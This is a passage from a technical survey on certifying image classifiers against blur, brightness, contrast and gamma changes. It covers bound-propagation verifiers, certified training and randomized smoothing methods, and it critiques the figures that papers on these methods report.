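In a full picture, the lower limits form the eroded version of the photograph and the upper limits form the dilated version. Erosion and dilation are two of the transformations that Pei and colleagues checked with VeriVis. The verifier must prove safe a set that contains both versions and every picture between them, including pictures with some pixels eroded and others dilated. Every white pixel in a stroke two pixels wide is next to a black one, so erosion with a 3 by 3 kernel deletes the stroke. The set for a digit drawn with such strokes therefore includes a blank picture. No blur could produce that picture, but it is in the set, so a better verifier would not help.

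Mziou-Sallami and Adjed used DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds, to test networks of three to nine layers on 50 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. The highest verified share of correctly classified images for any network was 30%, which a convolutional network reached on MNIST with 3 by 3 kernels. With at most 50 digits, the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 19% to 44%.

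The paper concludes that convolutional networks withstand filtering better than fully connected ones, that larger fully connected networks withstand it less well than smaller ones, and that CIFAR-10 networks withstand it better than MNIST networks. Each result could instead come from the proof method. Bounds loosen as they pass through more layers, so a deeper network can have fewer verified images without being more fragile. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in CIFAR-10 photographs, while an MNIST digit goes from black to white within a pixel or two, so the bounds for photographs start out narrower. The experiment counts only proofs, so it cannot separate fragile images from those the verifier could not decide.

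When the kernels were larger than 13 by 13, the verified share fell for every MNIST network except the smallest, which had three layers and 110 units. Every pixel of an MNIST digit has a black pixel within six pixels of it, so at this size the set for every digit includes a completely black picture. A network assigns that picture to one category, so the method can verify only digits in that category. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed suggest that the small network never learned to pick up details. If so, its score stayed steady for the same reason that the traffic sign networks seemed "robust" on the 50 km/h sign in thick haze.

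### Blur with a single strength

Brückner and Lomuscio give up generality to get tighter bounds. They cover only their sliding kernels $K_z = (1-z)I + zP$, which run from the unchanged picture to the fully filtered one. The full-strength kernel $P$ can be a camera shake at 45°, a box blur or a sharpening filter, for example. Once $P$ is chosen, the method has three steps:

1. Filter the photograph once with $P$. Every intermediate picture then follows without further filtering:

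$$x'_i = x_i + z\,\big((x*P)_i - x_i\big)$$

2. Put a linear layer in front of the network that computes this formula. Its only input is $z$, its weights are the differences $(x*P)_i - x_i$, and its constant terms are the original pixels.
3. Give the longer network to an existing verifier with a limit on $z$, and split the range of $z$ if the first attempt fails.

For the row 0, 0.9, 0 and a three-pixel average, full blurring gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3. At strength $z$ the row is

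$$0.3z, \quad 0.9 - 0.6z, \quad 0.3z$$

so at $z = 0.5$ it is 0.15, 0.6, 0.15. When the detector adds the three formulas, $z$ cancels and the score is exactly 0.4. The table compares this with the looser descriptions of the same blur.

| Description of the blur | Limits on the three pixels | Limits on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Any three-pixel kernel, separate limit per pixel | 0 to 0.9 each | −0.5 to 2.2 |
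| Blur towards the average, separate limit per pixel | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.9, 0 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| Blur towards the average, one shared strength | $0.3z$, $0.9-0.6z$, $0.3z$ | 0.4 |

Specifying the blur kernel narrows the limits, but the proof succeeds only when all pixels also share the same blur strength. This works as it does for a brightness shift, and splitting the range of $z$ again tightens the bounds.

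Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem about mixtures suits this family, as it does brightness changes, because a mixture of two pictures from the family is also in the family. Sharpening is the exception in practice, because it can push pixel values above 1 or below 0, and once these are clipped, pixel values no longer change linearly across the family.

Brückner and Lomuscio verified images on several standard benchmarks where the baseline could verify none. They describe their method as the first that can verify robustness to specific kernels, such as those for camera shake.

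The guarantee covers only mixtures of the sharp picture and one blurred picture. A proof for a horizontal streak nine pixels long, at every strength from 0 to 1, does not cover a streak five pixels long. In the nine-pixel family, all eight outer weights are equal at every strength, whereas the shorter streak has four outer weights at zero. Adding more target kernels fixes this at little cost. With strengths $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that are non-negative and sum to at most 1, the family

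$$K = \sum_{i} z_i K_i + \Big(1 - \sum_i z_i\Big) I$$

contains each target kernel $K_i$ at full strength, along with all their mixtures. Streaks of three, five, seven and nine pixels need only four inputs. The verifier then has more ground to cover, including mixtures of streaks that no single camera movement would produce.

### Verified, violated and undecided cases

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* introduces a tool called VeriDou and gives the fullest published counts for this kind of blur. The paper calls the single-strength family "restricted" and uses it for comparison. The networks, which have between 270,000 and 3.8 million parameters, come from five benchmarks of the annual verification competition. They range from a fully connected MNIST network to networks for CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and TinyImageNet (200 categories). The motion blur kernels are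 five, seven and nine pixels wide, so the longest streak is almost a third of the width of an MNIST image. Each proof attempt had a 30-second limit.

VeriDou passes each problem to an existing verifier, and three verifiers attempted the same 300 cases of horizontal motion blur:

| Verifier | Verified | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 69 | 48 |
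| Venus | 142 | 34 | 124 |

NeuralSAT proved 183 cases robust and αβ-CROWN found counterexamples in 73, so between 61% and 76% of the cases are robust. Venus's results alone give a wider range, from 47% to 89%. Venus runs on ordinary processors and the other two on graphics processors, which may account for much of the difference under a 30-second limit.

The direction of the blur makes a modest difference. With αβ-CROWN, verified cases fall from 169 for a horizontal streak to 138 at 45°, and counterexamples rise from 73 to 105. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues consider the results stable across angles. A diagonal line across a square kernel is about 41% longer than a horizontal one, so the blur at 45° is stronger for the same kernel size, which could explain the drop in verified cases.

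### Kernels with many free weights

A mixture of a horizontal streak and a 45° streak looks like two faint crossing streaks, and no mixture of the two gives a streak at 30°. VeriDou's own kernel family addresses this gap by giving every kernel weight a separate variable:

$$K(Z) = I + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,U_{ij}, \qquad l_{ij} \le z_{ij} \le u_{ij}$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is a kernel with a 1 at position $(i,j)$ and zeros elsewhere. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues cover every angle from 0° to 45° on a 5 by 5 grid by marking the eleven positions that a rotating streak would pass through and letting the weight at each vary from 0 to 1/5. The photograph is still fixed, so each blurred pixel remains linear in the variables, and so does the extra layer.

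The family includes much more than rotating streaks because the weights don't have to sum to 1. Eleven weights between 0 and 1/5 can add anything from 0 to 2.2 to the total, which controls the overall brightness, so the family combines blur with large brightness changes. In the three-pixel row, for example, if each weight can vary separately from 0 to 1/3, all three can be 0. The row then turns black and the detector misses the spot. This is a real failure within the allowed set, but it is caused by the loss of brightness rather than by blur.

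The paper includes a proof that the new family contains every kernel in the restricted one. The proof omits the limits on the weights, so it holds only when they are wide enough. They are too narrow in the rotating-streak example. Blurring a picture halfway to a five-pixel streak requires a centre weight of 0.6, but the printed limits allow only 0 to 0.2, or 1 to 1.2 if the identity kernel is added.

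After the blur, VeriDou can also add independent noise that changes each pixel value by up to 0.04, about ten steps on the 0-to-255 scale. This order matches a real camera, where blur arises before light reaches the sensor and noise arises in the sensor. It also keeps the problem linear, because blurring a noisy picture would multiply the unknown noise by the unknown kernel weights. But the noise removes the main advantage of a blur proof, its small number of inputs. A 9 by 9 kernel has 81 weights, and the noise adds one variable for every pixel value, up to 9,408 in these networks. Splitting the range of each input is infeasible with that many inputs.

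### The fall from 56.3% to 16.7%

The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* highlights a fall in "robustness accuracy" from 56.3% to 16.7% for horizontal motion blur, measured with αβ-CROWN. The counts behind it are:

| Allowed changes | Verified | Counterexample found | Undecided | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted blur | 169 | 73 | 58 | 56.3% |
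| Separate kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 | 45.0% |
| Separate weights, noise on half the pixel values | 75 | 163 | 62 | 25.0% |
| Separate weights, noise on all pixel values | 50 | 206 | 44 | 16.7% |

The fall comes from counterexamples, which almost triple. Harder proofs running out of time do not explain it, because undecided cases drop from 58 to 44. Under the combined changes, the true share of robust cases is between 16.7% and 31.3%.

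Adding noise to all the pixel values accounts for 85 of the 119 lost proofs, and separate kernel weights account for the other 34. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether classifiers are more fragile to blur than earlier proofs suggested. It does show that a proof about blur alone does not guarantee robustness to blur with noise, which matters for a camera that shakes in poor light.

It is unclear how much of the damage the noise would do by itself. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues report that noise alone produces counterexamples in only 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the network. For each network, the percentage matches the one they give in another experiment for noise of 0.01, a quarter of the amount in the combined tests. If the comparison did use 0.01, it understates what noise can do without blur. A run with noise of 0.04 and no kernel changes would show how much the noise does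 by itself.

In that other experiment, by contrast, the kernel weights also seem to matter more than the noise. With noise fixed at 0.01, letting the kernel weights change by up to 0.1 raised the share of cases with a counterexample from 0% to 85% on CIFAR-100 and from 20% to 70% on TinyImageNet. Increasing the noise to 0.04 then added only 3 to 12 percentage points across the five benchmarks. But 0.1 is a large change. If all 25 weights of a 5 by 5 kernel rise by that much, an evenly grey area becomes three and a half times as bright.

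Most of the counterexamples are less extreme than the family allows. Their structural similarity to the original pictures is typically around 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. When comparing networks, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues also discarded counterexamples whose perceptual distance from the original was too large. A person would probably recognize the object in many of them, though similarity scores cannot establish that for each picture.

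The 300 cases in each row appear to pool all five benchmarks and all three kernel sizes, which would leave 20 cases for each pairing if the split is even. The same photograph may count three times, once for each kernel size. Pooling also hides large differences between networks. Under the combined changes, VeriDou finds counterexamples in 99% of cases for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks but in 24% for Oval21, a group of three networks trained to be robust. The pooled figure of 16.7% applies to this collection of networks and may not be close to the figure for any one of them.

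### Ranges of angles and arbitrary kernels

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues also tried to verify whole ranges of angles. For streaks from 0° to 30°, αβ-CROWN verified 189 of 270 cases when the family was built from kernels at 0°, 15° and 30°. It verified 98 when the kernel weights could vary separately, and the number of counterexamples rose from 48 to 136. They interpret the extra counterexamples as failures at intermediate angles and in the surrounding region. Many of the kernels in that region are not streaks at any angle, so the counts do not show that a straight streak at, say, 10° causes an error. Running the classifiers on straight streaks at a few dozen intermediate angles would be a quick way to check.

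These counts are also hard to compare with those for single angles. By the paper's formula, a family built from three angles contains the family for each of those angles, so the combined family should be harder to verify. Yet αβ-CROWN verified 70% of the cases for the three angles together and 49% to 56% for each angle alone. The two experiments probably used different cases or blur strengths.

In a third experiment, the kernels start from random weights, and between 20% and 100% of the weights can vary. With 20% free, αβ-CROWN verified 132 of the 300 cases in the first of three groups, found counterexamples in 81 and left 87 undecided. With all the weights free, it verified 74, found counterexamples in 58 and left 168 undecided. Allowing more kernels cannot make a fragile case robust, so the verifier presumably found fewer counterexamples because it ran out of time. Because so many cases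 are undecided when all the weights are free, the true share of robust cases could be anywhere from 25% to 81%.

### Describing blur by frequency

Blur has a simpler description in terms of frequencies. A Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Blurring with a symmetric kernel multiplies the strength of each wave by its own factor and does not mix the waves, if the picture wraps around at its edges. For Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, the factor for a wave of frequency $\omega$ is approximately

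$$m_\omega = e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

At $\sigma = 1$, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps about 93% of its strength, and one that repeats every two pixels keeps about 1%.

A verifier can use these factors as its inputs. Turning the weakened waves back into pixels is a linear operation, so it can again be a layer in front of the network. To cover every Gaussian blur up to $\sigma = 1$, the factor for the 16-pixel wave must range from 0.93 to 1 and the factor for the finest wave from 0.01 to 1. The curved dependence on $\sigma$ is no longer a problem, because $\sigma$ does not appear in the computation.

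These limits preserve the average brightness, which the limits for arbitrary kernels do not. The average brightness is the wave of frequency zero, and its factor is always 1, so in the three-pixel example the sum stays at 0.9 and the detector's score at 0.4. But the other factors can vary independently, so the set includes pictures in which the coarse waves weaken and the fine ones stay at full strength, which is the opposite of what blur does. Grouping the waves into a few bands with one factor each would reduce the number of inputs, but the bands would still vary independently.

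### Training networks so that blur proofs succeed

Unlike the methods above, certified training changes the network so that more proofs succeed. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) applies this to blur, mainly motion blur from a shaking camera, because even slight blur could cause failures in critical applications.

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the pictures it uses. Certified training aims to lower the worst loss over the whole range of changes. For a blur of strength up to $s$, with $\theta$ standing for the network's adjustable numbers, the goal is

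$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0 \le z \le s} L\big(f_\theta(x * K_z),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Finding the exact maximum for every picture at every training step would take far too long, so certified training replaces it with an upper bound. Bound propagation gives a lower limit $\underline{m}_j$ on the lead of the correct category's score over each other category $j$, valid for every strength in the range. With the usual loss for classifiers, the worst case then satisfies

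$$\max_{0 \le z \le s} L \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

and training lowers the right-hand side. Suppose there are two categories, the correct one leads by 2 on the sharp picture, and the lower limit on its lead over the whole range is −1. The ordinary loss is 0.13 and the bound is 1.31. Certified training therefore keeps adjusting a network that already classifies the picture correctly, until either the network becomes more robust or its bounds become tighter.

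Such training usually targets independent pixel noise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses a seven-layer convolutional network with pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Blur with a single strength should be easier, because the bounds depend on one variable instead of thousands. To keep that advantage with fast interval bounds, the trainer has to merge the blur layer with the network's first layer before computing any bounds. Both layers are linear, so merging them does not change the network's output. In the three-pixel example, merging gives a score of exactly 0.4, while bounding the layers separately gives a range of −0.2 to 1.0.

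Training of this kind usually lowers clean accuracy, since the network has to satisfy the bounds as well as fit the pictures. Suppose an ordinary network has 90% clean accuracy and 45% certified accuracy, while a certified-trained one has 65% and 60%. If a share $q$ of pictures arrives with the most damaging blur in the range and the rest arrive sharp, the guaranteed accuracy is $90 - 45q$ for the first network and $65 - 5q$ for the second. The second is higher only when $q$ exceeds 62.5%. High certified accuracy for motion blur is therefore a good reason to choose a network only if the camera shakes most of the time.

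## Statistical guarantees from randomized smoothing

Bound propagation analyzes a network layer by layer, which limits the size of network it can handle. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions. It runs the original network, called the base classifier, on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier. If the most common prediction leads by a large enough margin, a short probability argument shows that no change to the image within some range can alter the result, however large the network is. This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

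### The argument for pixel noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the argument for changes to individual pixels in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Let $p$ be the share of all possible noisy copies that the base classifier puts in the winning category. If $p$ is above one half, the vote stays the same for every change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

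$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0 at $p = 0.5$, about 1 at $p = 0.84$ and about 2.33 at $p = 0.99$.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the vote soonest. Changing the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ and leaves its shape alone. The worst base classifier is one whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, because the cloud then moves straight towards them. For that classifier, the winning share falls to

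$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below $R$. Every other base classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well. The flat-boundary classifier does lose the vote just beyond $R$, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

On ImageNet, randomized smoothing with pixel noise reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of length 0.5 and 12% for changes of length 3. A brightness shift of 0.4 has a length of about 155, so pixel noise does not help against it.

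### Randomizing the setting instead of the pixels

Li and colleagues also use a vote, but they randomize the strength of the transformation. To protect against blur, their smoothed classifier blurs each copy of the image by a random extra amount. To protect against brightness changes, it brightens or darkens each copy at random.

An incoming picture may already have been through the transformation at an unknown strength $\alpha$, and the classifier then applies it again at a random strength $\varepsilon$. The argument works most simply if the two strengths add up:

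$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\varepsilon) = \phi(x,\alpha+\varepsilon)$$

The unknown change then only shifts the distribution of the random strength, so the large pixel distances no longer matter. Li and colleagues define a wider class of "resolvable" transformations, in which two applications equal one application at some other setting.

Two brightness shifts applied in sequence are equivalent to a single shift by their sum, provided no pixel values are clipped. Two Gaussian blurs are likewise equivalent to a single Gaussian blur whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii. Most other blurs don't combine this way. For example, applying a uniform nine-pixel motion blur twice produces a 17-pixel streak that is heaviest in the middle, which no single uniform motion blur can reproduce. TSS therefore covers Gaussian blur, which was awkward to handle with formal proofs, but not motion blur,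 which those proofs handled well.

### The Gaussian blur guarantee

Since Gaussian blur with squared radius $\alpha$ multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\alpha\omega^2/2}$, two blurs in a row multiply it by

$$e^{-\alpha\omega^2/2}\, e^{-\beta\omega^2/2} = e^{-(\alpha+\beta)\omega^2/2}$$

so they equal one blur with squared radius $\alpha+\beta$. Blurs of 3 and 4 pixels, for example, combine into a blur of 5.

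A squared radius cannot be negative, so the random blur needs a distribution on the positive numbers. Li and colleagues mainly use the exponential distribution, with density $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ and mean $1/\lambda$. If the picture arrives with an added squared radius $\alpha$, the total $t$ is at least $\alpha$ and has density

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda(t-\alpha)} = e^{\lambda\alpha}\cdot\lambda e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad t \ge \alpha$$

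Every total blur above $\alpha$ has become more likely by the same factor, $e^{\lambda\alpha}$. Before the change, the base classifier gave some other answer on at most a share $1-p$ of the copies. Afterwards it does so on at most $e^{\lambda\alpha}(1-p)$. The original answer keeps its majority if that number is below one half, which means

$$\alpha < \frac{-\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)}{\lambda}$$

With a mean of 10 and $p = 0.99$, the limit is about 39, equivalent to a blur of 6.3 pixels. At that strength the factor is about 50, so the share of copies with errors could grow from 1% to half.

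The bound is exact when all the base classifier's errors occur at total blurs stronger than $\alpha$. A real network may well come close to meeting this condition, since errors tend to appear as blur gets stronger. The bound is therefore tighter for blur than for a transformation with errors scattered through its range.

Li and colleagues also tried a uniform distribution and a folded Gaussian (the absolute value of a Gaussian variable), each with the same variance as the exponential. The exponential certified the largest average range on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same kind of calculation explains this, because with a standard deviation of 10 and $p = 0.99$ it gives a guaranteed squared radius of about 17 for the uniform distribution, 32 for the folded Gaussian and 39 for the exponential.

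### The brightness guarantee

For brightness, the random shift follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If the picture has already been brightened by $b$, the total shift has mean $b$ and the same spread. The worst base classifier gives the winning answer at every total shift up to $\tau\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and a different answer above that. Its winning share after the change is

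$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{b}{\tau}\right)$$

which exceeds one half when $b < \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. By symmetry, the same limit holds for darkening. With $\tau = 0.3$, covering shifts of up to 0.4 requires $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ to exceed 1.33, so the base classifier must give the winning answer on about 91% of the copies. With $\tau = 0.4$, the value in Li and colleagues' main ImageNet experiment, 84% is enough.

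### Contrast together with brightness

A contrast change alone is no harder than a brightness shift, because multiplying by $e^{k}$ and then by $e^{K}$ multiplies by $e^{k+K}$. The trouble comes when both change. Suppose a picture arrives with contrast and brightness parameters $k$ and $b$, and the classifier then applies random ones, $K$ and $B$:

$$e^{K}\big(e^{k}(x+b)+B\big) = e^{k+K}\big(x+b+e^{-k}B\big)$$

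The contrast change $k$ shifts the random contrast, as before, but it also multiplies the random brightness shift by $e^{-k}$. For example, reducing contrast to 60% multiplies the brightness shift by 1.67. This changes the distribution's shape as well as its position, so the simple shifting argument no longer applies.

Li and colleagues split the change in two. They work out how much of the vote the winning answer must keep if the random brightness shifts only stretch. For a contrast reduction, where $k \le 0$, let $z$ be the number for which a standard normal variable lies between $-z$ and $z$ with probability $p$. The remaining share is then at least

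$$\tilde p = \Phi(e^{k}z) - \Phi(-e^{k}z)$$

and a similar formula covers increases. They then apply the shifting argument to the stretched distribution. With $\sigma$ and $\tau$ as the standard deviations of the random contrast and brightness parameters, the guarantee holds if

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(\tilde p)$$

This is looser because the two bounds assume different worst cases, and no single base classifier matches both. The stretching bound assumes that the errors are at both extremes of brightness, while the shifting bound assumes that they are all on one side.

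The loss can be large. For $\sigma = 0.4$ and an image whose contrast has dropped to 60% with no brightness shift, the formulas require a winning share of 0.90 if the classifier randomizes only contrast, and 0.994 if it also randomizes brightness. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet results, widening the contrast range from 40% to 50% alongside brightness shifts of 40% lowered certified accuracy from 61.4% to 45.0%. Widening brightness alone from 40% to 50% lowered it only from 70.0% to 69.6%.

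A range of contrast and brightness changes also contains infinitely many combinations. Li and colleagues tighten the condition slightly so that it gets harder to meet as either change grows. They can then cover the whole range by checking the largest brightness shift with both the largest contrast increase and the largest contrast decrease.

### From votes to a guarantee

Nobody can run the base classifier on every possible random copy, so the method estimates $p$ from a sample. Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows, and Li and colleagues adopt their approach to estimating the vote:

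1. Run the base classifier on 100 random copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count in the candidate's favour.
3. Compute a lower limit on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and assume that all the other votes could go to a single rival.
4. If the lower limit is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise put it into the formula and check that the result covers the parameter range.

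For the same classifier, a smaller sample gives a smaller guaranteed range. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on $p$ is about 0.990, and with a mean squared radius of 10 the blur guarantee reaches about 39. If 991 of only 1,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.977 and the guarantee reaches about 31.

The sample size also caps the guarantee. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit on $p$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies, the largest certifiable brightness shift is about $3.8\tau$.

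More randomness lowers the share of copies that must agree, but it makes each copy harder to classify. The table shows this trade-off for ImageNet, with accuracies from Li and colleagues and required shares calculated from the formulas above.

| Range covered | Random setting | Required share | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | Exponential, mean 5 | 0.9996 | 0.0 | 63.4 |
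| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | Exponential, mean 10 | 0.986 | 51.6 | 59.2 |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | Exponential, mean 20 | 0.917 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Brightness, 40% either way | Gaussian, $\tau = 0.3$ | 0.909 | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| Brightness, 40% either way | Gaussian, $\tau = 0.4$ | 0.841 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Brightness, 40% either way | Gaussian, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.788 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The 0.0% in the first row is probably due more to the sample size than to the classifier. With 10,000 copies and a mean of 5, the cap on the squared radius is 32.9, so no image could reach 36. With the 100,000 copies that the paper specifies, the cap would be 44.4, and at least one of the 500 images would likely pass. The reported times also suggest a smaller sample. Blur and brightness took about 45 seconds per ImageNet image, while contrast with brightness took 326 seconds, even though most of the computation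 in each case is running the network. The certificates would still be valid with fewer copies, because the lower limit on $p$ accounts for the sample size.

### GSmooth for defocus, zoom and rotational blur

Defocus, zoom and rotational blur are not resolvable, and software may produce them without any simple formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the blur. It has the form

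$$\hat\phi(x,\theta) = H\big(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\big)$$

where $F_1$ encodes the strength $\theta$, $F_2$ encodes the picture, and $H$ turns the sum back into a picture. The design makes the blur almost additive inside the surrogate, since a stronger blur just adds a larger $F_1(\theta)$.

The match is imperfect. When an already blurred picture goes through $F_2$, its encoding may not have moved by exactly the amount that $F_1$ would have added. GSmooth covers the mismatch with a second source of randomness, Gaussian noise on the encoded values. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of the random strength and $\sigma_2$ that of the extra noise, and let $F_1$ be linear with slope $A_1$. The guarantee then covers strengths up to

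$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{M}, \qquad M = \max_{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\left\lVert\frac{\partial F_2(y_\xi)}{\partial \xi} - A_1\right\rVert^2}$$

where $y_\xi$ is the picture blurred at strength $\xi$. If the encoding moved exactly as $F_1$ predicts, the second term would vanish and $R$ would be $\sigma_1\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the same as for brightness. A larger mismatch shrinks the range. More noise compensates for it but also degrades the copies.

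A final correction accounts for the difference between the surrogate's images and truly blurred ones. If that difference is at most $\epsilon$, the range shrinks by a factor of $1 - A\epsilon$, where $A$ depends on the surrogate, not the classifier.

Hao and colleagues report the following certified accuracies. None of the methods they compared with could certify any of these blurs.

| Blur | Strength below | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
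|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational | 10 | 95.9 | 39.7 | 27.2 |
| Zoom | 0.5 | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| Defocus | 5 | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 |

Each blur has its own scale of strength, so the rows do not show which blur is hardest to withstand. Certified accuracy also depends on the two noise levels, ranging from 16.1% to 48.4% in a separate test of rotational blur on CIFAR-10. A low figure can therefore come from badly chosen noise as well as from a fragile classifier.

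GSmooth's guarantee also depends on two quantities that TSS does not need for Gaussian blur, $M$ and $\epsilon$. Both are maxima over the whole range of strengths, and if the search underestimates either one, the stated range is too large. With a single strength parameter, a fine grid makes a serious error unlikely, but the guarantee still depends partly on testing rather than proof. Hao and colleagues consider the effect of the surrogate's error negligible in practice. They report no results for ImageNet.

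### General Lipschitz for gamma correction and combinations

Gamma correction changes brightness by raising every pixel value to a power $\gamma$. A mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.25 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.71 at $\gamma = 0.5$, while black and white don't change. All values stay between 0 and 1, so none need clipping. Two corrections in a row are equivalent to one whose power is the product of theirs, because $(x^{\gamma_1})^{\gamma_2} = x^{\gamma_1\gamma_2}$. Gamma correction is therefore resolvable but not additive.

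*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) gives one procedure for all resolvable transformations and resolvable combinations of them. The procedure bounds how quickly the winning share $h$ can fall as the setting moves away from "no change". At each point, it finds the base classifier that would make $h$ fall fastest given its current value. Adding up these worst rates along a path of settings gives the furthest point at which the answer is still guaranteed a majority. For a Gaussian-distributed brightness shift, $\Phi^{-1}(h)$ falls by at most $1/\tau$ per unit of shift, which again gives the limit $\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

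For most combinations no such formula exists, so a program estimates the worst rates by sampling, once for each transformation, and reuses the result for every image. The estimates contain numerical errors. Korzh and colleagues show that finer sampling barely changes the curves and suggest a standard inequality for bounding the remaining error. The guarantee is strict only if the calculation subtracts that error.

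They tested 500 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 random copies of each:

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.5 to 1 | 66 |
| Gamma | 1 to 2 | 66 |
| Gamma and contrast | 0.8 to 1.4; factor 0.6 to 2 | 62 |
| Contrast and brightness | factor 0.6 to 1.4; shift of 0.4 either way | 62 |
| Blur, brightness, contrast and movement | blur 1 to 3; shift of 0.1; factor 0.95 to 1.05; 3 pixels | 20 |
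| Contrast and movement | factor 0.8 to 1.2; 25 pixels | 9 |
| Contrast, brightness and movement | factor 0.8 to 1.2; shift of 0.2; 15 pixels | 6 |

For gamma correction, an earlier smoothing method by Muravev and Petiushko reached 61% on the first range and 54% on the second. Korzh and colleagues note that this earlier method also accounts for the rounding of pixel values to 8 bits, which may explain some of the gap. For contrast with brightness, TSS reached 59% in their comparison, but a three-point difference on 500 images is weak evidence that one method is better. For blur alone, both methods reached 59%.

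Korzh and colleagues explain that combining wide contrast changes with movement makes the random copies so varied that the correct answer often gets less than half the votes. Their condition then fails regardless of the size of the change, so the low figures at the bottom do not show that the classifiers are fragile.

### CC-Cert and the probability of failure

A different kind of guarantee assumes that the setting is random and bounds the probability that the classifier fails. Korzh and colleagues cite CC-Cert (Pautov, Tursynbek and others, 2022) as an approach of this kind for cases where certainty is not possible. CC-Cert applies to the original network, without a vote, and does not require the transformation to be resolvable.

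The name refers to the Chernoff–Cramér inequality. Suppose the network gives its top category a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2. For the answer to change, the probability of at least one category must move by 0.25 or more, half the gap between them. Let $Z$ be the largest such movement under a random setting, and $d$ half the gap. Then for any positive $t$,

$$P(Z \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}}$$

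The verifier estimates the average on the right from randomly sampled settings and picks the $t$ that gives the smallest bound. The bound is reliable only if the estimate includes a margin for sampling error.

A network that fails on 1% of a brightness range shows how CC-Cert differs from TSS. If every shift in the range is equally likely, the network's probability of failure is 1%, which meets a requirement of at most 5%. But it does not count as robust in the verified fraction, because an attacker can choose a shift from the failing 1%. CC-Cert's figure therefore does not belong in the ordering of certified, true and tested accuracy. It suits a camera whose exposure varies without anyone choosing it, as long as the assumed distribution resembles the real one. If low sun is more common on a particular road than in the assumed distribution, the bound does not hold there.

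### The smoothed model and the original

The guarantees in TSS, GSmooth and General Lipschitz cover only the smoothed classifier. They do not apply if someone certifies a picture by voting but then classifies it with a single run of the base classifier. The base classifier may misclassify the picture at some brightness levels within the certified range, as long as it is right at enough others for the correct class to win the vote.

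Voting can also lower clean accuracy, because with a mean squared radius of 10, more than 90% of the copies have a blur wider than one pixel. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet results, the classifier smoothed for blur gets 59.2% of clean pictures right, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 76.2% and 88.6%. Li and colleagues write that they see no apparent loss of clean accuracy for resolvable transformations, which their brightness results roughly support but these blur results do not.

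A working system cannot take the vote over all possible copies, so it estimates the result from a sample. Near the edge of the certified range, the winning answer may hold only 51% of the full vote, and a sample of 100 copies would often be too small to confirm the winner. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to make the system abstain often while staying inside the certified radius. They propose certifying a smaller range in which the winner keeps a clear lead. For blur with a mean of 10 and $p = 0.99$, requiring the winner to keep 70% of the votes lowers the limit on the squared radius from 39 to 34.

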